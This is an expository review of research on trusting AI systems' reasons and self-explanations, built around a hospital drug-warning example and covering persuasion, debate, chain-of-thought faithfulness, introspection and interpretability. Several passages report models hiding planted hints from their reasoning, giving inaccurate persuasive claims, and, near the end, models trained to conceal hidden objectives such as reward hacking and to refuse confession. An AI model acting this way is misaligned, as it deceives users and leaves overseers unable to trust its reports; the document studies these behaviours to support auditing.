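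Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested whether reasons make people more likely to go along with a moral judgement. They divided 165 people in Russia into four groups and gave each person 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered without hearing anyone else. A second group answered on a video call with six confederates of the researchers, who all gave the same scripted answer. The other two groups heard recordings of a robotic voice that they believed was an AI system. For one of them, the voice also gave a sentence or two of justification, for instance that an option preserved more lives. On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answer went against the usual moral view.

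Venerina and colleagues report that people conformed more to the voice when it gave reasons than when it gave none, and that they conformed to the voice with reasons about as much as to the six confederates. Participants also wrote their answers on a private form. In the video-call group, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 per cent in the group that heard a voice with reasons. The researchers conclude that the reasons changed people's minds, whereas the confederates mostly changed what people were willing to say.

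The private forms give that conclusion little support. Spoken and written answers also matched in the group that heard the voice without reasons, differing only 0.8 per cent of the time, and the researchers say the voice hardly influenced that group. People may have felt no need to please a machine. The main measure is also a problem. The paper describes it as the distance between a participant's answers and the "predicted" ones, which came from the control group, and interprets a smaller distance as more conformity. But the control group had heard nobody, so answering as they did should be a sign of independence. Until the researchers clear this up, the result is at best suggestive. The experiment also did not compare good justifications with bad ones, so it could not show whether people would tell them apart.

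### Reasons chosen to persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence on how people respond to a large number of reasons. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did paid research beforehand and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the human persuaders did.

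The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI system and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This did not significantly improve their results. Limiting the AI system to messages of human length, written at human speed, did close the gap, and it then did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims was a better predictor of how far people moved than the number of accurate claims.

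The participants hardly noticed which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. They were as likely to feel that they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. In this respect, their check resembled the worthless one in the worked example. The researchers did not randomly vary how accurate the claims were, so these are only correlations. Most policy questions also have no established right answer, so somebody who changed her mind did not necessarily make a mistake.

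These conversations are also hard to place on either side of the dilemma's first premise. The AI systems gave many reasons, but a listener who checks none of 37 factual claims has only the system's word for each, so each is a further piece of testimony. She may be able to judge whether the claims would support the policy if they were true, and still have no idea whether they are true.

In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence. The researchers contacted people from the policy experiments again five to ten months later. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. They also found no lasting effect on donations.

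### Hearing two systems argue opposite sides

One proposed remedy for a persuasive source is to have a second source argue against it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues suggested that two equally capable AI systems could debate a question before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, who would decide which was right. They hoped each debater would point out the other's errors, including ones the judge would never have found.

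Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer the experimenters have assigned. They assign the wrong answer half the time, so the adviser's recommendation is no evidence of whether the answer is correct. The same is true in a debate, where each answer has an advocate. By design, the source's word has no value in these experiments, which measure only how well judges can assess arguments.

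Judges are bad at assessing a lone adviser's arguments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment by Khan and colleagues where judges agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in another study, human judges made many of their mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

Debate has often done better, but not always. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier results. Debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Short debates in which the judges had limited access to the information did not help. When nobody had private information, debate did not consistently improve on letting the judge answer alone. *AI Debate Aids Assessment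 of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already had strong opinions. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9 points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3.

Carro and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with 507 human judges. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life", and the researchers arranged for about half the judges in each condition to start with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate or talked to a single adviser, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both the debaters and the adviser. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With an adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change small enough to be chance.

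This is evidence that debate helped people, but weaker evidence that it helped more than an adviser would have. The judges who read debates happened to start 10 points lower than those who had an adviser, and so had more mistakes to correct. They finished about 9 points higher, but the percentages imply groups of only 92 and 80 people, so a rough 95 per cent interval for that difference runs from 6 points in favour of the adviser to 24 points in favour of debate. Even after reading debates, judges were right only 57.6 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers, so their answers would give an onlooker only a little more guidance than a coin toss.

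Judges had some sense of when they were right. Carro and colleagues pooled the judges who had read debates. The 28 per cent who were at least 85 per cent confident afterwards were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the whole pool. Combining judges' votes also seemed to help, but letting them discuss the question after the debate did not.

AI judges gained much less. When the researchers didn't tell them what to believe beforehand, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that could have been chance, and accuracy for Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Many of the AI judges already knew the answers fairly well, so an eloquent case for the wrong answer could lower their accuracy more than a case for the right answer raised it.

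All these comparisons also use an adviser that is wrong half the time, which real advisers usually are not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this by not forcing the single adviser to argue for false answers. It studies AI judges that score a stronger model's answers, with a critic that acts more like a checker than an advocate, and reports that debate still helps. For the doctor, though, it matters more whether debate does better than simply following the system. If 96 per cent of the system's warnings are correct, she would need to be an extremely good judge of debates to improve on that. A debate would be most useful to her for the new drug, where she has no such figure.

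### Relying more and relying well

Researchers generally call it overreliance when people in these experiments accept wrong advice. Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by how each case turns out. A person who is right 60 per cent of the time is sensible to follow a system that is right 99.999 per cent of the time, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They prefer to call reliance appropriate when the person follows whichever of the two she should expect to do better. By that standard, a doctor who accepts a false warning from a well-tested system may have relied on it appropriately. People in the experiments often accept wrong answers, but they may still have had a ground for accepting them.

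A good record supports following the system in general. To do better than that, the doctor has to identify the warnings that are wrong, and an explanation helps her only if it makes her more likely to do so. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes two ways a person's check can fail. The check itself may not catch a false claim, as when a doctor confirms a potassium level that is accurate but irrelevant. Or the person may do a good check incorrectly, perhaps by reading the wrong patient's chart. A clearer explanation might prevent the second kind of failure but not the first.

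Whether explanations help doctors catch a system's errors would be harder to measure in a hospital than in an experiment, because a good system makes few errors. Suppose a hospital's pharmacists compare 500 warnings without explanations to 500 with them, and 20 in each set are false. If doctors accept 12 of the false warnings without explanations and 15 of those with them, the explanations may have made the doctors more gullible, but a difference of three could easily be chance. The pharmacists would have much more data on the 960 correct warnings. If explanations led doctors to accept more of those, the hospital would see a clear improvement but might never find out whether its doctors had become better at catching the system's errors.

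## Experiments on whether AI systems explain themselves correctly

The doctor can use a system's explanation to check a particular claim or to decide whether to trust the system. Nobody can yet check the system's warnings about the new drug, so she needs to know whether it reaches them by something like pharmacology. She could ask it, but its answer would give her a reason to trust or distrust it only if the answer was faithful to how the system reached the warnings.

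A faithful explanation can describe a bad inference. If the system writes that it flagged the drugs because patients on this ward often do badly, that may accurately describe how it reached the warning, but it is no reason to think the drugs are unsafe together. It does mean the doctor should rely on the system less. A sound argument about potassium supports the warning even if the system reached it some other way, but it gives the doctor no reason to trust the next warning.

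A self-explanation therefore gives a ground for relying on the model's word only if it is faithful and the method it describes is good. Pharmacologists can judge the method. Faithfulness is harder to check, because nobody can simply look up a language model's operative reasons. Many researchers have built artificial cases in which they know one of the operative reasons because they put it there.

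### Planting a cue in the question

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe and criticise a common test. In their version:

1. A model writes a chain of thought and answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers pick one of the other options at random and ask the question again with a hint in its favour, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
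3. They keep the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option. The model always chooses the most probable next word, so it does not switch by chance.
4. They check whether the new chain of thought mentions the hint. If it doesn't, they count it as unfaithful.

The answer changed when the researchers added the hint and changed nothing else, so the hint must have been an operative reason. Turpin and colleagues used a similar test in 2023 and argued that chains of thought are systematically unfaithful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues wrote that a chain of thought could help people notice undesired behaviour, but warned against relying on it alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that models that used planted hints acknowledged them in only a minority of their chains of thought.

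Zaman and Srivastava got similar results with three small models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. For every kind of hint, at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought that led to a switch did not mention the hint.

Newer models seem to mention hints more often, though not always where a user would see it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before a separate answer for the user. Misleading hints influenced these models in 10,506 cases. The hint was mentioned only in the chain of thought in 55.4 per cent of these cases, only in the answer in 0.5 per cent, in both in about 32 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. Someone who read both parts would therefore have learned of the hint 88 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for someone who read only the answer.

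These rates determine how much the doctor could learn from an explanation that doesn't mention the ward. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the ward did or did not influence the warning, and that the system never mentions the ward when it had no influence. If the system mentions a real influence in 33 per cent of its answers, an answer that omits the ward lowers her probability that it had an influence from 50 to about 40 per cent. If she can also read the chain of thought and it doesn't mention the ward either, the probability falls to about 11 per cent. If the explanation does mention the ward, she can conclude that the ward influenced the warning, whether or not she can read the chain of thought.

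But the experiments may overstate how often a system would mention a real influence. A planted hint is a sentence or label in the question, so its words are part of the model's input. The drug-warning system, by contrast, may have learned during training that certain kinds of patient tend to do badly, and nothing in the patient's record states that pattern. A model that usually mentions a hint such as a professor's opinion might rarely mention a pattern like that.

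### Omission and unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava think the test is too harsh, because an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful. A language model performs too many steps at once for any paragraph to report them all. They had each model produce 128 chains of thought per question and calculated the probability that at least one in a batch would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the probability for Gemma was close to 90 per cent with 16 attempts. For the other two models it stayed below 50 per cent, and when the hints were data labels or black squares marking an option, extra attempts hardly raised it.

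This evidence is weaker than it sounds. If a model had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint on each independent attempt, it would have about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. But a doctor who read one explanation would still have an 87 per cent chance of not finding out about the hint. An omission also matters more when the omitted consideration changed the answer. If the system would not have issued the warning for a patient on another ward, the doctor needs to know that, and it makes little difference to her whether an explanation that leaves it out is called unfaithful or incomplete.

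More helpfully, they also found that even when a chain of thought did not mention the hint, part of the hint's influence on the answer passed through the text. A model might read that the professor favours B, write an argument for B, and then answer B because of the argument. The argument would then be an operative reason, but not the only one, and a reader would not know why the model had argued for B.

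*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) studies unfaithful reasoning that appears without a planted cue, including cases where a model reaches its answer by a plainly illogical step and doesn't acknowledge it. In a separate conversation, the researchers had each model look for illogical steps in its own reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a step in all 13 questions where a person had confirmed such an error. The paper says results like this suggest that the strongest models are aware of their logical errors. But the model also raised 40 flags that the paper counts as false positives, so only about a quarter of the questions it flagged had a confirmed error.

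### Altering or removing the chain of thought

Another approach is to change the chain of thought itself and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, testing an Anthropic assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the text short after each sentence and had the model answer from what was left. They also inserted mistakes, reworded the text, and replaced it with rows of dots.

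In one problem, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four. In its original chain of thought, the model multiplied the two figures and got the right answer, 7.2 per cent. The researchers then changed 24 to 20 in the chain of thought and had the model continue from there. It calculated 6 per cent and chose a wrong option, so its answer clearly depended on the written calculation.

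The chain of thought made little difference on many other questions. On easy school science questions, the model was right 96 per cent of the time with or without one, and having one changed its answer less than 10 per cent of the time. On algebra problems like the one about televisions, having one changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time and raised accuracy from 28 to 43 per cent.

Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relied on its written reasoning when it could not do well without it. This supports a common reply to the planted-cue results, that a chain of thought can leave things out and still be informative if the task is too hard to do without written reasoning. A reader who found a mistake in the television calculation would have had good reason to doubt the answer. The rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit seems to have come from the text's content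 rather than from the extra computation that a longer text allows. Rewording the text also made little difference, which counts against the idea that the model encoded hidden information in its choice of words.

One exception to this pattern is a set of logic questions on which a chain of thought raised accuracy by only one point, from 42 to 43 per cent, yet the answers depended on the text more than they did on any other set except the algebra. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. If that is because larger models can do more without writing, fewer kinds of question will need written reasoning as models improve, although people will also give those models harder questions. A model may need no written working to give a warning about two well-known drugs, but may need several steps to work out a dose that depends on a patient's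 weight, kidney function and other medicines.

A test like this can show that a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. That could justify the doctor in treating a mistake in the text as a reason to doubt the warning. But the test cannot show what led the model to write the text, so it would miss any influence the ward had on the warning through the argument.

### Using explanations to predict other answers

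Planted cues are also less useful for testing newer models, which are misled by them less often and so give researchers fewer cases to examine. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that avoids this problem, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help somebody predict what the model will do in similar cases.

In one version, a model reads a patient's details, judges whether he has heart disease and explains why. A second model sees the details and the judgement but not the explanation, and predicts the first model's judgement of a real patient who differs in one or two respects. It then predicts again with the explanation. If age decided the first patient's case, a faithful explanation should mention age, and the second model should then predict the judgement of an older patient more accurately.

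Mayne and colleagues measure the share of wrong predictions that the explanation removes:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, or 30 per cent. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. The models' explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the errors. Averaged across the models, they removed 43 per cent on questions about diabetes but only 6 per cent on moral dilemmas.

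Any sensible paragraph about heart disease might help with such predictions, whoever wrote it. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer:

| Models that gave the answers | Errors removed by their own explanations | Errors removed by other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
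| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues regard the consistent difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. That seems fair, but explanations from a model with no access to the one it was explaining provided at least 88 per cent of the benefit. The explanations were probably useful mostly because these models judge patients in similar ways.

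In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, an explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Of these tests, this one comes closest to what the doctor wants, because she could use an explanation to anticipate which other patients the system will flag. But the results are averages, so they do not identify which explanations are misleading. And an explanation that predicts the system's warnings perfectly may describe a bad method, in which case it also helps her predict the system's mistakes.

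### Whether a model can predict itself better than others can

A person usually knows things about her own mind that an observer would have to infer. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models have any comparable advantage by having them predict features of their own answers without first writing the answers out. For example, a model might have to give the second letter of the word it would use to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right prediction is "u".

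Untrained models did poorly, so the researchers trained each model on thousands of examples of its own behaviour. They then trained a different model on the same examples and compared the two on new kinds of question. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o is the more capable model, so it should have done at least as well if only the examples mattered. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama predicted it, at 49.4 per cent compared with 36.6 per cent.

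The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model itself. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent. The researchers suggest that a model makes these predictions by partly working out its answer internally and then identifying the feature it was asked about. That would explain why models failed when the answer was long, such as a film review.

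The advantage disappeared on a question closer to the doctor's concerns, whether a model would be swayed by hints or abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama's predictions about itself were right 74.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5 per cent of the time.

Later results are mixed. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compares models' stated judgements, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities they assign to sentences. A model's judgements tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked other models'. The paper also warns that one model may predict itself better than it predicts another simply because the two were trained differently, without any introspection. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) is more positive. Its tasks depend on a model's own arbitrary preferences,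 so general knowledge of AI systems should not be enough to complete them.

The most extensive negative evidence comes from *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026). The researchers measured how nine models behaved in tests of sycophancy, lying under pressure, bias and other tendencies, and then had the models predict the results. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without a chain of thought. The researchers scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 means that the predictions rose and fell exactly with the behaviour and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.04 when a model had only a description of the situation and 0.24 when it saw the exact test questions.

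That improvement had little to do with self-knowledge. When the researchers showed models the same questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted each model's behaviour about as well, at 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves were better still, at 0.35. The three larger models were no better than the smaller ones at describing themselves. The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was to lower its estimate of harmful behaviour, by about 15 percentage points compared with its estimate for AI agents in general.

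These findings do not really conflict with those of Binder and colleagues, who trained their models for the task and found the advantage only with short answers and not for sycophancy. But a hospital is much more likely to ask the kind of question Blandfort and Pawar asked. If the doctor asks the system how reliable its warnings about the new drug will be, she should expect a slightly flattering guess about AI systems in general. That guess may be worth something, but it gives her no reason to trust this system over any other.

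### Placing a state inside the model

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether language models' internal states affect what they write about their own thoughts, or whether they write about them only because people write about theirs. He did this at Anthropic by altering models' internal states. To obtain a pattern for the word "dust", for example, he recorded a model's internal states as it was about to answer a request to talk about dust, and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the pattern to the model's internal states during an unrelated conversation in which he had told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one.

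When Lindsey injected a concept into Claude Opus 4.1 at the most effective strength and place in the network, the model reported an injected thought and named the right concept on about 20 per cent of trials. A report counted only if it came before the model had written anything that gave the concept away. When Lindsey injected nothing, the model reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials.

A positive report from this model is therefore good evidence. By the rule of thumb for clean checks, its false positive rate is probably below 3 per cent, so it was at least six or seven times as likely to report a thought when one had been injected as when none had. A denial is very weak evidence, because the model denied or misidentified about 80 per cent of the real injections. Lindsey warns that details in the reports, such as how a thought felt, may be invented. When he asked only whether the model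 was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, just 2 of 50 trials suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

In a related experiment, he put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, and asked about it. The model normally described the word as an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier internal states, the model accepted the word as intended, which was wrong, since he had supplied it himself. The model's account of what it had meant to write thus depended on its internal states as well as the text of the conversation.

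Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results show a model inspecting its own states. They point out that in Lindsey's experiment "something has altered my internal states" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported these as injections too, even when instructed to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. They could not test the Claude models, because people outside Anthropic cannot alter those models' internal states.

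In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) raise a different doubt, that the task may be very easy. They disturbed the internal states of a model, OLMo 3 32B, during one of the nine sentences it read, and the model had to identify which sentence. It was right 89.6 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 11.1 per cent. But a simple statistical classifier reading the model's internal states was right 99.1 per cent of the time, and 37.2 per cent of the time even when it read those of an untrained version of the network with random settings. The disturbance evidently leaves an obvious trace, so a model that can report it may be unable to report anything subtler. The result was also fragile, since the model's accuracy fell to 37.7 per cent when the researchers disturbed the network a few layers further in.

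These experiments bear on the unfounded horn because they show that a model's reports about itself can depend on its internal states. That removes one objection to taking self-explanations seriously, but it gives the doctor little ground for relying on them. The researchers used large, artificial disturbances, while she is asking about the ordinary computation that led to a warning.

### Training models to report on themselves

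According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for certain features, then asked the models how much each feature counted. The models reported the weights accurately. A drug-warning system might similarly learn to count potassium three times as heavily as age, and then have to report that ratio. It could not find the ratio in a pharmacology textbook, because the experimenters had picked it at random.

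This design comes closest to testing what the doctor wants to know, because the weights are actual reasons for the model's decisions. It does not show that the model observes itself deciding, since, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, the model may have stored a fact about itself during training and recalled it later. The difference doesn't matter to the doctor as long as the stored fact stays true. But if a later update changed the weights and not the stored fact, the system would confidently report the old weights.

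Training can also make models better at explaining themselves. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites Plunkett and colleagues as evidence that training can help models report rules they have learned. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what their internal features represent, how their internal states affect one another, and which words in a question influenced the answer. A model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. The correct answers used in training came from interpretability methods, so errors in those methods could carry over into the explanations.

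Training can also change the behaviour that a model is learning to describe. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the models became better at predicting the behaviour in the records, but the behaviour itself shifted, so the trained models were partly describing how they had behaved before training. The improvement also did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour. A hospital that wanted a system to explain its warnings would probably have to train and test it on that specific task, and test it again after every update.

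Even so, when the drug is new, self-explanations can be checked sooner than the warnings themselves. Nobody knows yet whether a warning about the drug is correct, but the pharmacists could test today whether the ward influenced it by copying the patient's record, changing only the ward, and running the system again. If the system had written that the ward played no part and the warning disappeared, they would know that the explanation was wrong without knowing anything about the drug. They could build a track record for the explanations by repeating the test on thousands of records.

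After that, they might no longer need the explanations for anything they had thought to test, because they could see directly from the altered records what the warnings depend on. An explanation would still be useful if it mentioned something they had not thought of, such as the patient's other prescriptions, because they could then alter those too and see whether the warning changed.

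## What evidence from inside an AI system can and cannot support

The pharmacists can find out whether the patient's ward affects a warning by rerunning the system on altered records, but they can't learn how the ward affects it this way. Interpretability researchers examine the computation itself. They might find that the system had responded to something nobody suspected, and this finding would not depend on anything the system wrote about itself.

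A language model calculates a long list of numbers for each word or part of a word, and it updates the list at every layer, or stage of processing. Researchers who have the model can read all these numbers exactly, but the main difficulty is that the numbers have no labels.

### Reading and changing internal states

The simplest tool is a probe. To learn whether the drug-warning system registers low potassium, a researcher could record its internal states for thousands of patients and fit a formula, usually a weighted sum, that uses those states to predict whether a patient's potassium is low. If the formula works on new patients, the internal states contain that information. The Decoder describes a study that used about 100,000 human games to probe AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, for concepts such as king safety. During training, knowledge of the value of the pieces appeared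 first, and then basic opening knowledge developed quickly.

A probe can also find information that the system never uses. The potassium level is part of the input, so the internal states probably contain some information about it. And a probe finds only what the researcher decided to look for.

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without specifying in advance what to look for. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a language model's internal states from components called features. There are many more features than numbers in a state, but the autoencoder uses only a few at a time. This helps because a single number in a state usually helps represent many unrelated things, while a feature often responds to something recognisable, such as mentions of a disease. A person or another AI system labels each feature after reading the passages in which it is most active.

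The label describes when a feature is active, but not what the model does with it. To find that out, researchers change the feature's activity and see how the output changes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as it completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found active features for Texas, although the prompt did not mention Texas. When they suppressed those features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model reached "Austin" partly by way of Texas, though they also found a more direct path to that answer.

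They knew which features to alter because they had drawn an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer. The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, and works roughly like this:

1. Researchers train a replacement model, which imitates part of the original model's computation using features they can label. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million.
2. They run it on one prompt and add correction terms wherever it departs from the original. Nobody can interpret these terms.
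3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and discard those that contribute little.
4. They group features with related meanings by hand.
5. They intervene on the original model to see whether it responds as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they think even those capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

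### A self-explanation that the internal evidence contradicts

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

The attribution graph instead shows two parallel paths through the model, and nothing in it corresponds to carrying a 1. One path estimates the size of the sum at roughly 92. The other uses the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95.

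The same last-digit feature turned up in unexpected places. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the year volume 36 of a journal came out. It correctly predicted 1995, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. So the feature affects the last digit of the model's answers.

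Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add in whatever way worked during training, and learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by a process that resembles turning the hands of a clock. Neither account of addition looks much like carrying digits. The two may be compatible, since a helix can record a number's size along its length and its last digit as an angle.

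The model's explanation still gives a good supporting reason, since anyone who follows it can confirm that the answer is 95. But someone who took it for the operative reason would expect mistakes mainly in sums that involve carrying, whereas a model that works as the graph describes could go wrong wherever its rough estimate was too far off. One sum doesn't show how often self-explanations are wrong, which the behavioural tests measure better.

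Lindsey and colleagues also tried a medical case. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. When asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, her pregnancy and, more weakly, her blood pressure led to features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and those led to its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder, a possibility the model had also represented.

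This was a textbook case. In a less clear-cut one, a man had swollen ankles and got breathless on the stairs, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model was comparing the likely diagnoses or had some other basis for the question. They caution against trusting a model's medical answers based on such evidence without a human expert.

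For the new drug, though, evidence from inside the system could help show whether its earlier warnings are relevant, which a track record alone cannot do. Suppose researchers found that the system's warnings about established drugs depended on features representing delayed electrical recovery of the heart, and that its warning about the new drug depended on the same features. The confirmed warnings would then have some bearing on the new one, but much less if the new warning depended mainly on features representing the patient's ward. A pharmacologist would still have to judge whether the method suited the new drug.

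### The part of a model's activity that it can report

If a model's account of its own arithmetic is wrong, this may be because the relevant computation never reaches the part of the model that produces such accounts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides evidence that such a part exists and is small.

For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers' tool, the Jacobian lens, calculates which change to an internal state would make the model more likely to produce that word, now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. The researchers can then take any internal state and list the words it makes the model more likely to produce. For instance, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the list just before the model gave it as its answer. When they replaced the pattern for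 soccer with the pattern for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

The researchers then divided the model's representation of each concept into the part the lens picks out and everything else. The lens part typically accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the representation's variance. Swapping that part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time. Swapping the rest did so only 5 per cent of the time, and this effect vanished when they stopped the concept from re-entering the lens part.

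So a model's reports about itself can depend on something real inside it, as the experiments with injected thoughts also suggested. But other activity can influence an answer without being available for report. In one test, the model read a passage set in the past and had to supply the next word. It used the right tense, yet "past" never appeared in the lens. When the researchers instead asked when the events took place, "past" did appear while the model read the same passage. The tense affected the model's computation in both cases, but it was available for report only when the question required it. A drug-warning system might likewise use the patient's ward without being able to report it.

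According to Anthropic's summary, a model with this reportable part suppressed could still speak fluently and recall simple facts, but lost its more complex abilities. Self-explanations may therefore be more informative about multi-step problems than about quick judgements, much as the written chain of thought mattered most on hard questions. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. Its basic form detects only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, which excludes many medical terms.

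### Tests on models with planted secrets

An attribution graph can look convincing and still be wrong, so it helps to test these methods where someone already knows the answer. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how training rewarded its answers, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

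That is encouraging for auditing, but it is hard to say how much of the success was due to evidence from inside the model. Some of the study's tools, such as having the model write the user's next message instead of its own, need only the model's text. With only four teams, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent, and the same people cannot repeat the test once they know the answer.

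In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could run the test thousands of times. They made 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

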